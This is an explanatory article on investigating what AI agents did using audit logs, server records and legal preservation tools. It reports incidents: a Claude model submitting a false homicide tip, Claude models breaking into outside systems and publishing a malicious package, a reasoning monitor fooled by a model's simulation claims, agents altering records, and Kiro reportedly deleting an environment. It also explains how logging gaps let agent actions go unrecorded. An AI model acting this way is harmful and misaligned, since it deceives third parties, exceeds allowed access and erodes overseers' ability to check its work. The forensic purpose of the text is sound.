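# Reconstructing AI agent actions from records the agent did not control

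## What an agent's own log misses and who else keeps a record

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The software that carries out these calls usually keeps a log. When that log is incomplete, lost or wrong, investigators can turn to records the agent did not control, such as the logs of websites it visited, cloud accounts it changed and mail servers it used. Most of the methods come from digital forensics, the study of what people and programs did on a computer. Agents make this work harder because one agent may act thousands of times in a session, often under an account it shares with people or other agents, and the summary it writes at the end may be false.

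### The Philadelphia tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model was in an automated test that required it to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them, and one page concerned an unsolved killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page described no perpetrator. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but those instructions did not forbid other form submissions.

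Anthropic could later quote the task, the instructions and the text of the tip. The police had only a tip dated July 18, purportedly from someone who might know something about the case, and a spam flag. Nothing in that description identifies the sender as a machine. KSL's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* reports that the tip never went on to the Real-Time Crime Center for vetting and that the police had no evidence of unauthorised access to their systems. The police learned of the incident only when Anthropic notified them on Wednesday, October 7, and then found the entry in the site's tip records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The notification came 81 days after the submission, and the department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

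So both sides seem to have had a record of the tip from the start, and nobody had looked. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, five days after the tip, but the review at first covered cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model attacks a practice target. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, describes how the search widened, drawing on Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the report that disclosed the tip. Reviewers next checked runs that could have reached the internet, including tests that allow access on purpose. They looked first for incidents as serious as the break-ins Anthropic had disclosed on July 30 and September 9, found none, and then turned to less serious cases.

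Most of the cases in the October report came out of that review. If the tip did too, the order of the work suggests that the review reached it late, both because the model was supposed to be online and because the harm was slight. The police complaint also covers detection and reporting together, so some of the 81 days may have passed after Anthropic found the tip.

### From model output to outside effect

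The software around the model is the *harness*: it runs the model, executes its tool calls and usually writes the log. A *run* is one continuous execution of an agent on a task. The *agent trace* is the log of a run's prompts, outputs, tool calls and results, kept by the agent's own side. A form submission by a typical browsing agent goes through these steps (Anthropic's test software may differ in detail):

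1. The model produces a block of text that names a tool and gives its arguments: the browser, the address of the page, the words for each field. Nothing has happened outside yet. The company that serves the model may log the request and the reply.
2. The harness reads the block, checks it against its permissions, and refuses it or goes ahead. It may write the call to the trace now, or wait until it has a result.
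3. The harness passes the call to the browser, which runs as a separate program. The operating system may log the process, and the browser may keep a history.
4. The browser sends a request over the network. A name server, proxy or firewall on the way may log the destination and the time, though encryption usually hides the content.
5. The website's server receives the request and may write a line to its access log. A content delivery network, a service that answers requests on the site's behalf, may write another.
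6. The site's application accepts the form and stores it as a row in a database. This is the outside effect. The row is itself a record, and the database may log the change separately.
7. The reply travels back. The harness may cut it to length, writes it to the trace and hands it to the model, which then describes in its own words what it did.

The trace gets its entries at steps 2 and 7, but the effect happens at step 6. A trace entry is therefore good evidence that the model issued a request and that some reply came back. Anyone reading the trace has to infer what happened in between, and that inference is usually but not always sound.

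In *The limits of Claude's web access*, Saxton (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read web pages over two days in September 2026, and found that most of the time Claude had not read the page itself. Claude Code first sends the site's hostname to Anthropic to check it against a blocklist. For Reddit and the BBC, this check stopped the fetch before any request went to the site, so their logs would correctly contain no record of it. CNN's server returned an error code to Claude but the normal page to an ordinary request, so an entry in CNN's access log would be evidence that Claude visited the page, but not that it read it. These were small, informal tests of one company's tool, but the distinction between a call, a request and a page read holds for any browsing agent.

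### How gaps arise

A *gap* is a period or action for which the agent trace is missing, incomplete or doubtful. The simplest cause is a crash. If the harness crashes between steps 6 and 7, the trace ends on a call without a result, and a reader cannot tell whether the form was submitted. Worse, a restarted agent may find no result, assume the submission failed and submit the form again.

Some operators (the people or organisations that deploy an agent) keep only a sample of their traces to save on storage. If a harness kept one run in ten, chosen at random, it would have a 90% chance of discarding the trace of a single harmful run, and about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of discarding the traces of all four if there were four such runs. Sampling works for measuring average performance but is close to useless for finding a rare event.

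A trace can also look complete when parts of it are missing. A harness may store only the first few thousand characters of a long tool result. It may also compact the context. A model can take in only so much text at once, so on a long task the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a model-written summary. This does no damage if the harness has saved the original elsewhere. If it saves only the current context, the summary is the only remaining record of what may be several hours of work.

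An agent can also make changes that the harness doesn't record. Suppose an agent writes and runs a script that changes 400 customer records. The trace holds only one command and the output "done", though the database may have a record of all 400 changes. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, cause the same problem on a larger scale, because each may write its log in a different place or keep no log at all.

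People and routine clean-up jobs delete traces, and an agent could too if it has write access to the folder that holds its log. In published case studies, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. But in September 2026, Anthropic assessed four real incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and it found that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. Four incidents is a small sample, but when part of a trace is missing, a crash or a storage setting is still a better first guess than sabotage.

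Even a log with nothing missing can mislead if the model reported something false. For example, the trace might contain the model's statement "I read the article and it confirms the figure" when that statement is untrue. An investigator can check the statement against the tool results, but not from the final summary alone.

Finally, investigators can miss a trace even when it is complete. For its first scan in July, Anthropic chose roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. It relied on an AI agent's search to select them, and the search missed a set of transcripts that also had access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including sub-agent logs, for signs such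 as public internet addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further incident of that severity. This suggests that outside records are useful even when the trace is intact, because a list of the machines that had sent traffic to the internet would not have depended on anyone's belief about which ones could.

### Who else keeps a record

An *outside record* is a record of an agent's action that the agent could not write or alter at will. Some outside records, called *environment-side records*, come from the systems the agent acted in, such as a cloud account or a database. The agent's operator often owns the system, which makes the record easy to get but somewhat less independent. An agent with administrator rights may be able to switch the logging off, and a log the agent can edit is no longer an outside record.

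A *counterparty record* is an outside record held by another party to the action, such as a website, a mail recipient or a payment processor. The police tip entry is an example. A single run can leave such records with many parties. In the most serious of the four break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with a disposable email provider and used it to publish three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Anthropic had the transcript. Without it, the email provider, PyPI, the owners of the fifteen systems and the vendor might each have held a record of part of what happened, but none would have had reason to connect its record with the others.

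A record kept by an outside party can still contain fields that the agent supplied. The police site stored the tip, but the model supplied the text, so the text is evidence only of what the model typed. The date is independent evidence if it came from the site's own clock. Nearly every record in the table below has both kinds of field, and the table gives the usual case for each type of record.

| Record | Who controls it | What it shows | What it cannot show |
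|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trace (for comparison) | The operator, sometimes the agent | Prompts, tool calls, results as the harness received them | Whether the outside effect took place |
| Model or API provider's log | The provider | That an account or key sent a request, and when | What the harness did with the reply |
| Cloud audit log | The cloud provider writes it, the operator configures it | Which account or role changed which resource | Which run was using that account |
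| Web server or CDN log | The site or its delivery network | The request, its time, source address and status code | Whether the model read or used the page |
| Website's stored submissions | The site | The text it received and when | Whether a person or a program wrote it |
| Database transaction log | The database's owner, often the operator | Which rows changed and in what order | Ordinary reads, or the reason for a change |
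| Version-control history | The code host and anyone with a copy | What changed in the code | Who really wrote it, since the author can set the name field |
| Email headers | The recipient's mail provider, for the part it adds | Which server delivered the message and when | Whether an agent composed it |
| Payment record | The processor or bank | Amount, time, payer's account and payee | What the agent had instructions to buy |

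Many of these records expire, some within days. And some actions never produce one.

### Three questions to keep apart

Investigators need different evidence to establish whether the action occurred, whether this run caused it, and why the agent did it. They can too easily mistake a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to the next.

Outside records are most useful for establishing whether an action occurred. The police site's records contain the tip, whatever any model wrote about it. Such records matter most when the agent's own account is misleading. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. An upload record at PyPI would show that three versions of a package arrived, regardless of what the model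 believed about its surroundings.

It is harder to establish whether a particular run caused the action. Systems record a *principal*, the account or role under which something happened, and many runs can share one. A public tip form may not even record a principal. In another of the four break-ins, four runs of the same evaluation, all with Claude Opus 4.7, attacked the same company. The company's logs might show that somebody downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. To tell which run did what, an investigator would have to match times, addresses or the exact text of requests against whatever remains of the traces.

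Outside records offer little evidence of why an agent acted, and the agent's own trace is less helpful than it looks. In July Anthropic reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation, as it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September because of experiments on the model, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's words alone. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the transcript and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model mostly carried on, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed each tool result from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system. Such experiments need the tool results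 as the model first saw them. If the harness truncated them, the experiments may be possible only if the system that sent the results kept a copy.

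## Listing the gaps and securing outside records before they expire

Some outside records last only a few days, so an investigator often has to ask for them before knowing which ones matter. A sensible order of work is:

1. Freeze the agent trace. Stop the run, turn off any clean-up job that touches its logs, and copy everything the harness wrote, including sub-agent logs, saved contexts and settings. Compute a hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) and work only on copies.
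2. List the gaps, with the earliest and latest time each could cover.
3. List every credential and destination the run could have reached, whether or not the trace mentions it.
4. Name the likely record holder for each one.
5. Add the holder's retention period to the earliest time in the gap. This gives a deadline for each record. Send the requests in order of deadline, even if the most important record comes last.

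Records on temporary machines need to be saved before step 5. GitHub, the code-hosting service, destroys the machines it provides for automated jobs as soon as each job ends, and keeps only the job's log. The log contains what the commands printed, so it omits any network call or file change that printed nothing.

The list in step 3 should come from the settings, meaning the keys in the agent's environment, the accounts its browser was logged in to, and the network rules. The trace is a poor basis for the list because it is the record in doubt. But an agent can also gain access while it runs, as Mythos 5 did when it opened an email account and used a leaked credential, so what remains of the trace is still worth searching for new accounts and keys.

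### Finding the gaps

Many harnesses number their entries and record a time for each. Model providers also return token counts with each reply (a token is a word or part of one). Here is part of an invented trace:

| No. | Time (UTC) | Entry | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | 14:02:07 | Model reply | 40,000 | 300 |
| 212 | 14:02:08 | Tool call: list files | | |
| 213 | 14:02:09 | Tool result, about 700 tokens | | |
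| 214 | 14:02:14 | Model reply | 41,000 | 200 |
| 215 | 14:02:15 | Tool call: run clean-up script | | |
| 219 | 14:31:40 | Model reply | 56,000 | 400 |

Entries 216 to 218 are missing, call 215 has no result, and 29 minutes go by without an entry. The token counts suggest how much text is missing. A harness typically sends the whole conversation again with each request, so the input should grow in a predictable way:

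new input ≈ previous input + previous output + tool results and messages since then

At entry 214, the sum matches the actual input count (40,000 + 300 + 700 = 41,000). At entry 219, the sum is 41,200 before any tool results, but the actual count is 56,000. About 14,800 tokens, or roughly 11,000 English words, reached the model but are missing from the trace. A sharp fall in the input count would more likely mean that the harness had compacted the context.

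Each sign can have an innocent explanation, but several in the same place are much harder to explain away. A slow script could account for the 29 minutes, and a harness that writes several logs at once may skip numbers. The token sum is approximate because some harnesses drop the model's earlier reasoning or add reminders that they don't log, and some providers count cached input in a separate field.

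These checks miss a trace that stops early or a sub-agent that kept no log, because nothing inside the file is out of order. Comparing totals can help. If the provider's usage page shows 900 requests for a key and the traces for that key contain 840, then 60 requests are unaccounted for.

The remaining check is to take each effect in an outside record and look for a logged call that explains it. Suppose the cloud log for the invented run shows three deletions at 14:10 under the agent's role, but no logged call mentions them. The script in call 215 is the most likely source, though another run with the same role could have made them. Deleting a log can also leave a record. Anyone with enough access can delete a GitHub workflow run (an automated job) and its log, but GitHub records the deletion in its audit log.

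### What providers keep by default

Cloud providers usually log changes by default and leave it to customers to turn on logging of reads. Google Cloud's Data Access logs, which cover reads and changes to stored data, are off by default for every service except the BigQuery data warehouse because of their size, according to the *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. These logs also cover calls to Google's own MCP servers, which offer tools to agents through a common protocol. An agent could therefore make hundreds of these calls and leave no audit record unless somebody had already turned the logs on. Google Cloud then keeps the logs for 30 days, compared with 400 days for logs of administrative changes.

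Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* describes a log of changes whose entries customers cannot edit or delete. However, Azure records someone fetching a secret only if a separate setting is turned on. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, each search of CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud audit log, covers one account and one Region. An investigator who checks only the usual Region will therefore miss a server that the agent started in another.

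Logs of code activity and web traffic have the shortest retention periods. GitHub keeps its audit log for 180 days but Git events, such as copying or pushing code, for only seven, according to *Exporting audit log activity for your enterprise*. Cloudflare, a large content delivery network, does not keep its customers' web request logs unless they turn retention on. It then keeps the logs for at least three days and at most seven, according to its *Logpull API FAQ*.

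How long model providers keep records depends on the product and the contract. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for which the company requires 30-day retention, and says that it does not keep conversation content for other models by default. But Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* describes deletion within 30 days for API customers generally, so it makes sense to request records within that time whatever the model. For agents they host, both companies keep sessions until the customer deletes them.

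| Record | On by default | Default retention | Needs earlier setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail event history | Management events | 90 days | Data events, longer retention |
| Google Cloud Admin Activity logs | Yes, and nobody can turn them off | 400 days | Nothing |
| Google Cloud Data Access logs | BigQuery only | 30 days | All other services |
| Microsoft Azure activity log | Changes, rarely reads | 90 days | Resource logs, longer retention |
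| GitHub audit log | Yes | 180 days | IP addresses, API requests, streaming to another system |
| GitHub Git events | Not visible on Free and Team plans | 7 days | Streaming, for longer retention |
| GitHub workflow logs | Yes | 90 days | Up to 400 days for private repositories |
| Cloudflare web request logs | No | None | 3 to 7 days, or export to the customer's own storage |
| OpenAI API abuse-monitoring logs | Yes | Up to 30 days | Nothing, but approved customers can exclude content |
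| Anthropic API prompts and replies | Only for listed models | 30 days | Exemption from the 30 days, with Anthropic's approval |

Mail and payment providers' periods vary by product and plan, so it is best to ask them on the first day.

The Philadelphia police heard of the false tip after 81 days. By then, the Git events, web request logs and model logs in the table would have expired under their default retention periods, and a CloudTrail entry would have had nine days left. Anthropic's staff found the January break-in in August, at least 182 days later. Of the default periods in the table, only Google's 400 days would still have covered it.

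Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider stores no prompts or replies after answering. This is spreading to more capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that watches for misuse across many requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says the company can exempt organisations from its 30-day rule. The investigator then has to ask the customer for the records. Even under a zero-retention contract, though, Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it.

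### Ways to get the records

The quickest way to secure the records is for the operator to export them from its own cloud, code and model accounts. This has to be done by someone with the right access, since only an organisation's owners can view its audit log on GitHub. The export may also need to run continuously. OpenAI, for example, keeps compliance logs for enterprise customers for 30 days and expects customers who want them for longer to download them regularly.

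The first step in getting a record that somebody else holds is to ask for it. A website owner has no general duty to answer, but may want to know what happened.

A preservation letter asks the holder to stop deleting records, but not yet to hand them over, which is easier to agree to while lawyers consider whether to release them. In US civil cases, a party that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant records, and Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court act if that party loses electronic ones. A company outside the dispute usually has no such duty, so the letter it receives is only a request.

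A subpoena compels a holder to produce records, but in a civil matter somebody normally has to file a lawsuit first, and a log kept for seven days will be gone by then. The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 also bars companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from disclosing the content of customers' messages, except in listed cases. The exceptions include consent but not civil subpoenas, so an operator can usually get the content of a mailbox it set up for its agent. It is less clear who could consent for a disposable account that the agent opened by itself. The Act does let providers give private parties records other than content, such as login times.

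Government investigators can demand content under the same Act with a warrant. Section 2703(f) also lets them require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, with one renewal for another 90. Private investigators and operators can't use that section.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation gives similar powers to public authorities. McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* explains that since August 18, 2026, authorities in every member state except Denmark can order a service provider to produce data within 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency, and to preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30. eucrim's *E-evidence Regulation and Directive Published* presents these cross-border orders as a faster alternative to mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another for help. But *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) points out that the orders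 are for criminal proceedings. An operator that wants to know what its agent did would therefore have to persuade the authorities that there was a crime to investigate.

The ordinary 10-day deadline may still be too slow, since it is longer than Cloudflare's or GitHub's seven-day retention period, so a preservation order should come first. Bird & Bird note that the Regulation covers only data already stored at the time of the order, so it can't be used to start new logging. On the day the Regulation took effect, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported significant gaps in implementation in the Netherlands and many other member states.

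### The preservation order against OpenAI

Courts can also order a model provider to stop deleting logs. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other news organisations brought against OpenAI, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused a wholesale preservation order in January 2025 and asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the deleted chats instead. By May, OpenAI still had not said it would do so without an order. On May 13, Wang directed it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

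The plaintiffs suspected that people who used ChatGPT to access news articles were more likely to delete their chats. OpenAI (2025) objected that nobody had produced evidence of this, that compliance would take months of engineering, and that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users. The privacy objection seems strong if most of the saved chats were unrelated to the case. District Judge Sidney Stein still upheld the order on June 26, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025).

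The two sides later agreed to narrow the preservation order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to save new logs on September 26. OpenAI kept what it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue preserving logs for accounts linked to about 90 web domains the plaintiffs had named.

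The order covered API traffic as well as consumer chats, so it would have preserved many agents' requests. It could not restore logs that OpenAI had already deleted, and OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) states that it did not affect zero-retention customers. Access to the saved logs was disputed separately. In November OpenAI was publicly resisting a demand for 20 million conversations, and Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs.

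The list of domains is a better model for an agent investigation than the original order. An investigator who can name one API key and a two-hour window asks for far less of other people's data than the newspapers did, so the record holder has less reason to refuse.

### What to ask for

A request should identify the account, address or key and the period, and ask for:

- The raw records in their original format, with the query that produced them. Screenshots and summaries leave out fields that may matter later. The CloudTrail console puts at most 200,000 events in one file, so a file of exactly that size is probably incomplete.
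- A definition of each field, including which values came from the client and which the holder removes. Google Cloud redacts the caller's identity in some entries, for example.
- The time zone, the precision, how the holder sets its clock, and what moment each timestamp marks. Cloudflare's Logpull service selects records by when it wrote them to disk, which is later than the request itself. The period should therefore run past the end of the gap.
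- Any sampling or filtering rules in force on the day of the action, since the holder may have changed them afterwards.
- A hash of each file, which the holder should compute at export, with the date and the name of the person who made it. This lets others check for later changes and may also help if the records go to court.

If the record holder finds nothing, the investigator should ask which logs were searched, whether logging was on at the time, how far back the logs went and what permissions the searcher had. On Google Cloud, a person with only the Logs Viewer role cannot see Data Access logs in their default location, so a search there can return nothing even when the records exist.

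## Cloud audit logs: changes to accounts, servers and storage

A cloud customer creates, changes and deletes servers, storage and accounts through the *control plane*, the provider's programming interface for managing them. The provider's website, its command-line tool and an agent's script all send requests to this interface. The provider has to check who is making each request and whether they have permission, so it already has most of the information for an audit record. It keeps audit records mainly so that customers can trace faults and break-ins.

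### One record, field by field

In the invented run above, the cloud log contained three deletions at 14:10 that no logged call explained. Here is an invented AWS CloudTrail record for one of them, cut down to the most useful fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| eventTime | 2026-11-12T14:10:32Z | When AWS finished handling the request |
| eventName | DeleteBucket | The action: deleting a bucket, a container for files in Amazon's S3 storage service |
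| userIdentity | AgentRole, session run-0417, temporary key ASIA…7Q | The principal and its credentials |
| sessionContext | Issued 13:55:04, source identity "dana" | How and when the principal got the credentials |
| sourceIPAddress | 203.0.113.64 | The network address that sent the request |
| userAgent | aws-cli/2.31 | The client's description of itself |
| requestParameters | bucketName: q3-reports | What the client asked AWS to delete |
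| errorCode | Absent | AWS reported no error in this field |
| requestID | 8F2C…19 | The storage service's identifier for the request |
| eventID | 51d0…e4 | CloudTrail's identifier for the record |

According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, each event's timestamp comes from the clock of the machine that served the request and marks when the request finished. A harness that logs calls as it sends them will therefore show earlier times, even if both clocks are accurate.

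AWS sets the times and identifiers and observes the network address. The client supplies the user agent, and any program can send a false one. The principal is more reliable than the user agent because AWS has checked that the request was signed with the temporary key. However, this check cannot establish who was using the key.

Failed requests also leave records, so an entry is only evidence of an attempt until someone has checked for an error. A missing errorCode does not always mean the request succeeded, because some services put the error in responseElements instead. CloudTrail omits requestParameters larger than 100 KB, so the record of a very large request may name the action but lack its details.

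Google Cloud, Azure and Kubernetes (software that runs programs in containers across many machines) keep similar records under different names:

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | eventName | methodName | operationName | verb, objectRef |
| Principal | userIdentity | principalEmail | caller | user |
| Client address | sourceIPAddress | callerIp | clientIpAddress | sourceIPs |
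| Result | errorCode | status | status | responseStatus |
| Record identifier | eventID | insertId | eventDataId | auditID |

Kubernetes writes no audit log unless an administrator gives it an audit policy, which also determines how much of each request is logged. An agent that deletes a container inside a cluster may therefore leave no record in Kubernetes. CloudTrail would not normally record the deletion either, because the request went to the cluster's own control plane.

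### Deleted buckets and unread logs of reads

CloudTrail separates *management events*, which are mostly changes to resources such as buckets and roles, from *data events*, which are operations on their contents. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail logs requests about whole buckets by default but not requests about the files inside them.

Suppose an agent reads a customer list from a bucket, deletes all 50 of the bucket's files and then deletes the bucket. By default, CloudTrail records only the last step. S3 only deletes empty buckets, so an investigator can infer that the bucket was empty by then. The log would not show who emptied it or whether anyone had read the customer list.

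With data events turned on, the log would also contain the read. If the agent deleted the files in one batch, the log would contain one record for the batch and one for each file, 51 in all. AWS charges extra for data events, which gives many operators a reason to leave them off. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, they also have to be turned on for the browser and code interpreter in AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting agents.

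If the bucket belongs to another company, CloudTrail can deliver the record of a file operation to both the requester's account and the bucket owner's, provided both have logging set up. But when an agent asks for a role in another company's account and AWS refuses, AWS does not log the refusal in that company's CloudTrail. The better place to look for the attempt is the log of the account the agent started from.

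### Tracing a role back to its caller

A *role* is a set of permissions that people, programs and AWS services can use for a limited time. A user who wants to use one requests temporary credentials, and the records of later actions then identify the role but not the user. In the invented case, an investigator could find the caller as follows:

1. Copy the identifier of the temporary key from the deletion record. AWS sometimes leaves this field empty, in which case the session name and the time of issue are the best substitutes.
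2. Search every Region for an AssumeRole event, the request for temporary credentials, whose reply contains the same key identifier. CloudTrail keeps the reply but leaves out the secret part of the key.
3. Read userIdentity in that event to find the caller.
4. If the caller was also using a role, repeat the search with that role's key. AWS calls this *role chaining*.
5. Compare the result with the source identity, if there is one.

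The *session name*, run-0417 in the example, is a label the caller chooses each time it assumes a role. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, nobody can change the *source identity*, "dana", during a session, and it carries over when the session assumes another role. But AWS does not control the initial value, so if the agent requested the credentials itself and no rule restricted what it could enter, "dana" is only what the agent entered. An administrator can prevent this with a rule that accepts only the caller's own user name.

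Ideally, the harness requests new credentials at the start of each run and uses the run's number as the session name. Every record then points to one run, as long as the agent cannot get other credentials. Sample code in an April 2026 AWS post on agent security uses a fixed session name, "agent-data-reader", so operators who copy it unchanged will have to tell runs apart by their temporary keys.

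If an agent runs in a cloud function or container, AWS may issue the credentials to that resource, and a field called inScopeOf can identify it, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. The investigator then needs to know which agent runs used the resource at the time. If the caller used a role owned by another company, the role owner's log shows the caller's account number and an internal identifier, while the user's name is in the caller's own log. Both records carry the same sharedEventID, so the two companies can confirm they are looking at the same request.

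### Marks for requests from agents

At its re:Invent 2025 conference, AWS launched previews of four Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers that it hosts. By March 2026, AWS had added two labels to the requests these servers pass to other AWS services. One marks the request as coming through an AWS-hosted MCP server, and the other identifies the server. Customers can use the labels in permission rules, for example to let a developer delete files directly but not through an agent that uses one of these servers.

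In the audit log, the MCP server's name appears in the invokedBy, sourceIPAddress and userAgent fields. This makes the requests easy to find, but the record lacks the agent's network address, which should be in a separate record of the tool call. AWS's sample tool-call record for the main AWS MCP Server includes the call's parameters and an MCP session identifier. The tool names in this record lack the prefix that the agent's software displays, so a search for the exact name shown in the agent trace may find nothing. In the sample record for AWS's SageMaker Unified Studio MCP server, asterisks replace the arguments and results.

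AWS's documentation is inconsistent about which of these records customers get by default. The April post classifies requests passed on by MCP servers as data events, which customers must turn on, but the SageMaker documentation shows one as a management event. An investigator should check both.

Agents also commonly reach AWS in a way that leaves no mark. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro can run AWS's command-line tool with a developer's credentials. The request bypasses the MCP server, and the record looks the same as if the developer had typed the command. The clean-up script in the invented run could have worked this way. So although a mark is good evidence that a request came through an agent's tools, investigators cannot infer from a missing mark that a person made the request.

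Customers who run their own MCP servers can have the server add a tag such as "AccessType: AI" when it requests credentials. The tag appears in the AssumeRole record, but it is weaker evidence than AWS's own labels because anyone who can change the server's code can change the tag.

### Late and repeated records

CloudTrail delivers records some time after the event, so a search soon after an incident can miss some. When a delivery is unusually late, or when CloudTrail later corrects a record or fills in missing information, it adds a field called addendum that gives the reason. An investigator should repeat the first export a few days later and compare the two. Log file entries are in no particular order, so the investigator also has to sort them by eventTime.

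Counting records can overstate how much an agent did, because one action can produce several records. A correction is a new record that refers to the original by its eventID. An MCP tool call and the AWS request it causes are separate records. If two *trails* (settings that copy records to storage) cover the same account, each can store its own copy of an event. These copies should have the same eventID, so duplicates are easy to remove. Records of one action in two accounts have different eventIDs, so the investigator has to match them by sharedEventID.

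### What log validation proves

A trail usually copies records to a bucket that the customer controls, where someone with enough access could edit or delete them. CloudTrail can make such changes detectable:

1. It computes a hash of each log file that it delivers.
2. Every hour, it writes a *digest file* that lists the new log files and their hashes. As AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describes, each digest also contains the signature of the digest before it.
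3. It signs the new digest with a private key that the customer doesn't have.

If someone edits a log file, its hash no longer matches the one in the digest. If they also edit the hash in the digest, the digest no longer matches its signature, and they cannot make a new signature without the signing key. Deleting a digest breaks the chain, because the next digest contains the missing one's signature. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, validation can also establish that CloudTrail delivered no log files during a given period, so an investigator can distinguish an hour with no log files from one whose log files were deleted.

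Validation covers only the logs CloudTrail delivered. An administrator, or an agent with administrator rights, could have stopped the trail, excluded data events or turned off validation before the incident. Each trail has its own validation setting, which AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* describes as on by default for new trails created in the console.

Changes to a trail's logging are management events, so they should appear in CloudTrail's event history, which works without a trail. An investigator should search it for StopLogging, DeleteTrail, UpdateTrail and PutEventSelectors (which changes the events a trail records). The results can show which principal reduced the logging and when, but they cannot replace data events that CloudTrail never logged.

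A validated log also proves only which credentials were used to make a request. If an agent used a stolen key, a valid log would record its actions under the key owner's name.

### The Kiro disruption

In December 2025, a disruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one Region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that it lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, an AI coding tool. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the newspaper's account came from four unnamed people, one of whom said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds the newspaper's claim that Kiro decided to "delete and re-create the environment". Amazon has an internal report on the cause but did not publish it.

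Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It has since required peer review for access to production systems. The Decoder reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

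The newspaper described a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", but also said that the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, so it seems to dispute the incident's effect more than its existence.

If Amazon's internal systems keep records like CloudTrail's, these could settle several of the disputed points:

| Question | What the records could show | What they would leave open |
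|---|---|---|
| Did someone delete and recreate an environment? | The delete and create requests, with times | Why anyone chose to do it |
| Did Kiro send the requests? | The role, the session and perhaps the client | Whether Kiro or the engineer sent them, if Kiro used the engineer's credentials directly |
| Was the role misconfigured? | Changes to its permissions before the disruption | Which permissions Amazon meant it to have |
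| Did a second incident affect AWS? | Any changes to AWS resources at the time | Whether customers noticed |

An investigator could not tell from the records whether this was a user error or an AI error, because both accounts may be largely true. Kiro may have chosen a destructive fix, and the role may have wrongly permitted it. Amazon argues that any tool could have caused the same problem. That is convincing about the permissions, but it leaves open whether an engineer with the same access would have deleted the environment. To answer that, an investigator would need Kiro's own trace, including the engineer's instructions.

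Later written accounts are a poor substitute for these records. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document for a later Amazon meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI was not the cause.

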